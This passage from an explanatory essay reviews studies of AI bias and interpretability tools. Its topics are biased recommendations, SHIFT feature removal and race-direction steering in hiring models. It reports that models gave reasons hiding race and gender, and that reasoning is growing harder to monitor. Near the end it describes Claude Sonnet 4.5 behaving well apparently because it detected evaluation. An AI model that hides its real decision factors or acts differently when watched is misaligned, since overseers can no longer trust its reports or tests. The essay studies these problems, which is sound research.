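| Clinicians: man is African-American | 0.84 | 0.72 | **1.54** | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: man is Muslim | 0.85 | 0.98 | **1.49** | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: man is African-American | 1.10 | 0.89 | **1.55** | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: man is Muslim | 0.73 | 1.07 | **1.72** | 0.78 | 0.83 |
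| Clinicians: model advises police or shows flag | – | **2.74** | **2.82** | **1.57** | 0.87 |
| Non-experts: model advises police or shows flag | – | **2.87** | **3.82** | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts were significantly biased. With biased recommendations, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. If people would call the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 means they would call them for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. With biased flags, neither group was significantly biased.

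Biased recommendations had a similar effect in hiring. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people followed a simulated model's race-biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people in such an experiment chose candidates from different groups at equal rates when they had no AI.

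### Flags that people mostly ignored

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left people enough leeway to correct for the model's shortcomings. But the last row of the table suggests that non-experts stayed unbiased because they paid little or no attention to flags from either model and decided much as they would have without AI. There is no evidence that they could tell bad flags from good ones.

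Clinicians responded to flags from the unbiased model but not to those from the biased one, which looks more like good judgment. The researchers suggest that the biased model raised so many flags that clinicians found them unreasonable. That may be right, but judging by the confidence intervals, the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is only borderline significant.

The paper also doesn't report a direct test of flags against recommendations. The intervals suggest that flags clearly reduced the bias against Muslim men, but when clinicians and non-experts are considered separately, the difference for African-American men could be due to chance in each group. Because the situations were invented, nobody knows which men would really have become violent, so the study can show that people treated groups equally but not that they sent the right help.

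Other evidence suggests that removing a recommendation changes more than how often people agree with it. In Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. The researchers measured how much evidence people needed before saying yes:

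c = −½ × ( Z(H) + Z(F) )

H is the share of real themes that someone accepts, F is the share of false ones, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A lower c means the person says yes more readily. Compared with having no AI, recommendations lowered c by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by only 0.09, which wasn't significant. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed the change.

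### What the chart and the flag add to an attribution

A chart of how often a model flags people in each group can reveal that it flags Muslim men more often than other men in the same situation, which an attribution for a single output can't do. But the chart is the same for every case, so it can alert people to the model's bias without helping them identify which recommendations to reject. The disclosures to loan reviewers had the same limitation.

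The flag describes the situation without the recommendation that usually comes with an attribution, leaving the decision to the person. But "risk of violence" is itself a prediction, not a fact, and the biased model based it partly on race and religion. The instructions also told people to call the police for men who might be violent, so anyone who believed the flag had little left to decide.

A flag would be more useful if people could check it. Adam gave Nadis the example of an employer who sees "possible lack of experience" on an application instead of an instruction to reject it. The employer can compare that flag with the candidate's work history, whereas a dispatcher can't look up whether a stranger will turn violent. But if a biased model attached the flag mostly to Black applicants, the employer might never notice that white applicants with equally short careers didn't get one, even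 if every flag were accurate. The employer would also need something like the chart to see that, and neither experiment combined a flag with a chart.

Leaving out the recommendation also makes decisions slower. Benk and Miller's participants took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence themselves, compared with 28.9 seconds when they got a plain recommendation. A parole board can probably spare the extra 20 seconds, but an emergency dispatcher may not be able to.

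## Removing gender and race from inside a language model

A chart can warn people that a model is biased, but it doesn't stop the model from relying on gender or race. In a language model, researchers can sometimes find the internal activity that corresponds to such a concept and switch it off. This can correct the bias, and it also tests the explanation, because if the model's decisions depend on its internal representation of gender, removing that representation should change them in a predictable way.

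### Male professors and female nurses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried this on a classifier that guesses people's occupations, using the same collection of biographies as the professor and teacher experiment. Their training data contained only male professors and female nurses. A classifier could therefore get every training example right by learning to recognise either occupation or gender, and the labels didn't show which one the researchers wanted.

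They built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, a classifier that recognised only occupation would match all of the occupation labels and half of the gender labels, and one that recognised only gender would do the reverse.

The actual classifier's predictions matched occupation 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time. Since the four groups were the same size, it must have been right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the time for female professors and male nurses.

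Most methods for fixing such a classifier need some counterexamples, such as labelled biographies of male nurses. Marks and colleagues wanted a method that worked without any.

### Splitting a model's activity into recognisable pieces

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list, or neuron, often seems to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the whole list as a sum of a few patterns chosen from a large dictionary:

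x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the list of activations, each v is a fixed pattern, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the current text. The term b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the patterns don't capture. Training pushes the autoencoder to make ε small while using as few patterns as possible. In this study, the dictionary had 64 times as many patterns as x had numbers, but nearly all the strengths were zero for any given text.

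Researchers call these patterns features, but they are inside the model, while the features that SHAP scores are inputs such as columns, words and pixels. Because so few of the patterns are active at once, each one tends to correspond to something a person can recognise. Crowd workers found them significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

The next step is to find the internal features that drive the classifier. Marks and colleagues defined a feature's effect as the change in the classifier's error when its strength is set to zero:

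effect of feature i = error( fᵢ = 0 ) − error( fᵢ unchanged )

Testing thousands of features individually would be slow, so the researchers estimated their effects by applying Integrated Gradients to internal features instead of pixels. Because these estimates are attributions, they could have some of the usual problems. But the researchers used them only to choose which features to test by removal.

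For each of the 67 internal features on the shortlist, the researchers searched a large public collection of text for the passages that activated it most strongly, read them, and looked at which words became more or less likely without the feature. They judged 55 features irrelevant to occupation, including one that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero. They call the method SHIFT.

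### Occupation and gender accuracy before and after

The table shows accuracy on the balanced set. The last column gives the occupation accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst.

| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
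| 55 internal features removed, chosen using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 internal features removed, chosen by judgment (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck, an alternative that also needs no counterexamples, classifies a biography using only how closely it matches a list of concepts. The methods in the two rows that mention balanced labels had an advantage over SHIFT, because the researchers used the test data's gender labels to pick what to remove. SHIFT did as well or better without those labels. After SHIFT and more training on the original male professors and female nurses, the classifier was as accurate overall as one that had learned from all four groups.

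This result is hard to explain unless the 55 features carried information about gender. Damaging a classifier at random should make it worse, but removing these features made it 27 points better at recognising occupations and nearly eliminated its ability to recognise gender. However, by the same arithmetic as before, accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from about 99% to 92%, and retraining only brought it back to about 95%.

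Marks and colleagues say SHIFT works without anyone knowing the unintended signal in advance. Their experiment doesn't fully test this, because they judged the features themselves and had chosen gender as the unintended signal. In the bone-age study, explanations were much less useful to people who didn't know what its researchers had planted. A stronger test would give the 67 features to people who knew only that the task was to recognise occupations. They might well pick out the gender features, since female-associated language is an odd reason to call someone a nurse, but a less familiar shortcut would be harder to spot.

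The comparison with neurons is also a little unfair, because the researchers removed the same number of neurons as internal features, and the work of one feature may be spread over many neurons. On a grammar task in the same paper, fewer than 100 internal features explained most of the model's behaviour, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

### Hiring prompts that stopped working

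Bias that researchers build into a small classifier is easier to study than bias that a commercial language model picks up in training. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for bias in eight models that employers could use, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three since replaced by newer models.

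The researchers gave each model real résumés and asked whether to interview the candidate for an IT job. They changed only the name and pronouns to make versions of each résumé for Black and white men and women. They measured bias as the difference between the groups' interview rates. Because the résumés are otherwise identical, this measure doesn't require knowing which candidates are the best qualified.

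Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs about fairness. These instructions worked in a simple prompt, where the four open models (whose internal workings anyone can download) had racial gaps of less than two percentage points.

The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding Meta's name, the job's locations and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. The racial gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the prompt asked for brief reasons before the answer, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

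All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The passages about diversity on Meta's careers page don't seem to explain this, because the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted them. Similar prompts with text from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps. The paper doesn't establish what causes them.

An employer who tested an anti-bias instruction on bare résumés would have concluded that it worked. Even the more realistic prompts left out things a real employer would include, such as a detailed job description, so the gaps in actual use could be larger or smaller.

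### Reasons that never mentioned race or gender

Karvonen and Marks checked the reasons that models wrote out before deciding, in every condition with a significant gap. They searched for words about race and gender, and had GPT-4o read the reasons too. Neither check found any mention of race or gender, so a recruiter who read the reasons might not detect the bias.

The researchers also tested a version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, since some earlier work suggested that such models describe their reasoning more honestly. It selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10–11 percentage points more often. The researchers read its reasoning for the 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and again found no mention of either.

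In one pair, the candidate had about 20 years of IT experience, mostly in the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. The candidate got an interview under the name Tamika Williams because the skills were "transferable", but was rejected under the name Todd Baker, partly for having little experience at modern technology companies. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

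A borderline decision can flip for trivial reasons, so race or gender may not have caused this change or every one of the other 62. But trivial reasons should favour each group about equally often, so they can't explain a consistent gap of 10 points. The written reasons left out something that affected the decisions overall. The hiring assistant in Kuhl and Bush's experiment also gave false reasons, but the researchers had programmed it to do so.

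Karvonen and Marks suggest that the problem depends on the task. A model may need to write out the steps of a difficult calculation to get the answer, so the text is likely to reflect what it is doing. But it can form an impression of a résumé without writing anything, and almost any résumé can support a reasonable argument for or against the candidate.

They also found some signs of race and gender in the models' later layers while the models were writing reasons that mentioned neither. They treat this result cautiously because it comes from a few models and because they had enough freedom in the analysis to find patterns by chance.

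### Moving every candidate to the midpoint

Instead of asking a model to ignore race and gender, the researchers tried to stop it from telling candidates apart by them. Their method doesn't need a sparse autoencoder, but someone has to name the concept in advance:

1. Run texts about people of each race through the model, and average the activations for each group at every layer. The texts came from a separate set of invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending.
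2. Take the difference between the two averages, scaled by how much each number normally varies. This gives a direction, u, that represents race in that layer.
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move its activations to the midpoint:

v′ = v − ( ⟨v, u⟩ − b ) u

Here v is the original list of activations, v′ is the edited one, and ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. If white candidates average 3 along the race direction and Black candidates average 1, every résumé ends up at 2. The researchers did the same for gender and applied both edits to every word and layer. Setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint had badly damaged the Gemma-3 models in early tests.

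The edit reduced the gaps to under one point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. The next table shows whether the edit also lowered the four open models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, or changed the share of all candidates they accepted under the realistic prompt.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
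| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting the bias. That doesn't seem enough to explain the last row, where the rate for Gemma-3 12B rose by 13.5 points. Closing a 12-point racial gap by accepting more white candidates would raise the overall rate by six points, and closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add another six. The edit probably also made this model more lenient in general. Gemma-3 12B also lost the most on MMLU.

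### Colleges that the models treated as signs of race

The researchers also removed the names and pronouns and added a line about a college alumni group. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the internal edit greatly reduced this gap too.

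The race direction came from other texts, in which names or explicit statements indicated race, so removing it should have made little difference if the models had preferred Howard for its teaching or location. The result suggests that the college affected the decision because the models took it as a sign of race. This isn't conclusive, as the researchers acknowledge, because colleges differ in other ways and the direction might capture some of those too.

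A feature attribution can't provide this kind of evidence. In the loan experiment, the chart attributed the prediction to the college, and people had to work out that Bryn Mawr was a proxy for gender. The removal test wouldn't have helped there either, because the loan model was a weighted sum, with a weight for each college and no internal representation of gender to remove.

### What removal can show that a chart can't

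People can judge whether a chart that lists "experience" as the main reason for a rejection seems sensible, but the chart gives them no way to check that judgment. The claim that a model relies on an internal representation of race can be tested by removing the representation. If the claim is right, the removal should close the gap between otherwise identical résumés and leave the model's other abilities and decisions mostly unchanged. The first prediction held in all four open models, and the second held better in some than in others.

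This is like cutting the source tag out of a horse photograph, except that the edit is made inside the model instead of to the input. Changing the input is often easier, and Karvonen and Marks discovered the bias by swapping names. Working inside the model is more useful when the input can't be edited cleanly, because gender is spread over a whole biography or the model infers race from a college. It can also fix the bias, whereas swapping names only measures it.

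### Wrong labels, leftover proxies and disputed judgments

Passing such a test doesn't prove that an explanation is complete. A person names an internal feature after looking at the text that activates it most, and the name may not fit the rest of what the feature does. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread some of the most famous examples of neurons with several unrelated functions. He also objects that using a sparse autoencoder means studying a second model instead of the original.

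Removing features can expose some labelling mistakes, because switching off a badly labelled feature is likely to have unexpected effects. It is less reliable for detecting features that combine two concepts. Removing a feature that responded to both women and nursing would reduce gender bias, but would also remove legitimate evidence about occupation.

Some of the bias may also be in parts of the model that nobody has labelled. The autoencoders for Pythia-70M left 1–15% of the variation in the activations unexplained. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) presents circuits for the same biographies task in which some of the parts that affect the output belong to this remainder. A person who reviews only the named features can't judge those parts.

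Moving candidates to the midpoint can leave proxies in place. It removes the difference between the groups' averages along one direction, but a model could represent race in more complicated ways. The model could also use a feature that correlates with race without representing race at all. For example, deleting a model's concept of age wouldn't close an age gap that comes from the length of credit histories.

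Research on "unlearning", which tries to make models forget dangerous knowledge, gives another reason for caution. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the methods it tested seem to hide hazardous cybersecurity knowledge instead of removing it. Karvonen and Marks claim only to stop a model's knowledge about race from affecting its decisions, not to erase all of it. But if the information is still there, the bias could return with a new kind of prompt, as it did when the anti-bias instructions were used with a longer prompt. It is reassuring that the edit also worked with different companies and with colleges, though all the tests were about hiring for IT jobs.

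Although the experiment can show that a model uses gender, someone still has to decide whether it should. That was easy when the task was to tell professors from nurses, but about a third of the people in Dodge and colleagues' study didn't object to using race to predict reoffending. Removing gender can also be the wrong choice, as Corbett-Davies and Goel argued about COMPAS scores for women.

Finally, these methods need full access to the model. Karvonen and Marks could measure the bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but they couldn't edit it because the companies don't release the models' internal workings. A recruiter who rents one of these models can't edit it either, and a rejected candidate has even less access.

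### Reading internal activity in 2026

Some of the technical details now look dated. Neurons seem easier to interpret than they did in 2024, when Marks and colleagues gave up on judging them by hand. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of some newer image models are easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap used language models' neurons to steer behaviour about as well as methods that need special training. If these results hold up, auditors might be able to do something like SHIFT without first training a sparse autoencoder, which was one of its main drawbacks.

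Leading companies have also become less interested in complete explanations of how a model works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving towards more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

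One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may be becoming a less useful guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In 2025, the hiring models had already left race out of their reasons on a task that needed no steps. A model that can do more without writing anything down has more opportunities to leave out factors like race.

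According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a trained researcher has to interpret the output of older tools such as sparse autoencoders. Anthropic has therefore developed tools that translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the sparse autoencoder's dictionary of patterns with ordinary text. One copy of the language model describes a list of activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

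These descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the model has inferred it from context. A tool that produces them might show that a hiring model had inferred from a candidate's college that the candidate was Black, even if race didn't appear in the model's written reasons. But any competent language model that reads "she" will represent gender, whether or not gender affects its decision. To find out whether it does, someone would still have to remove the concept from the model or change the input, and see whether the decision changes.

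Fluent text is also easy to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, though they became more informative as training went on. The team therefore checked its main findings with independent methods. Other tools also make errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy data had corrupted some readings from a tool that lists the concepts in a model's middle layers, and they improved the tool.

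Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly, but doesn't yet consider those that turn activations into text reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

Researchers can also use removal to test whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. In Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted the direction that represented being evaluated. The same experiment is worth trying on hiring models. A bare résumé with two different names looks much like a bias test, which might be one reason the models treated candidates equally until the prompt looked more like a real job.
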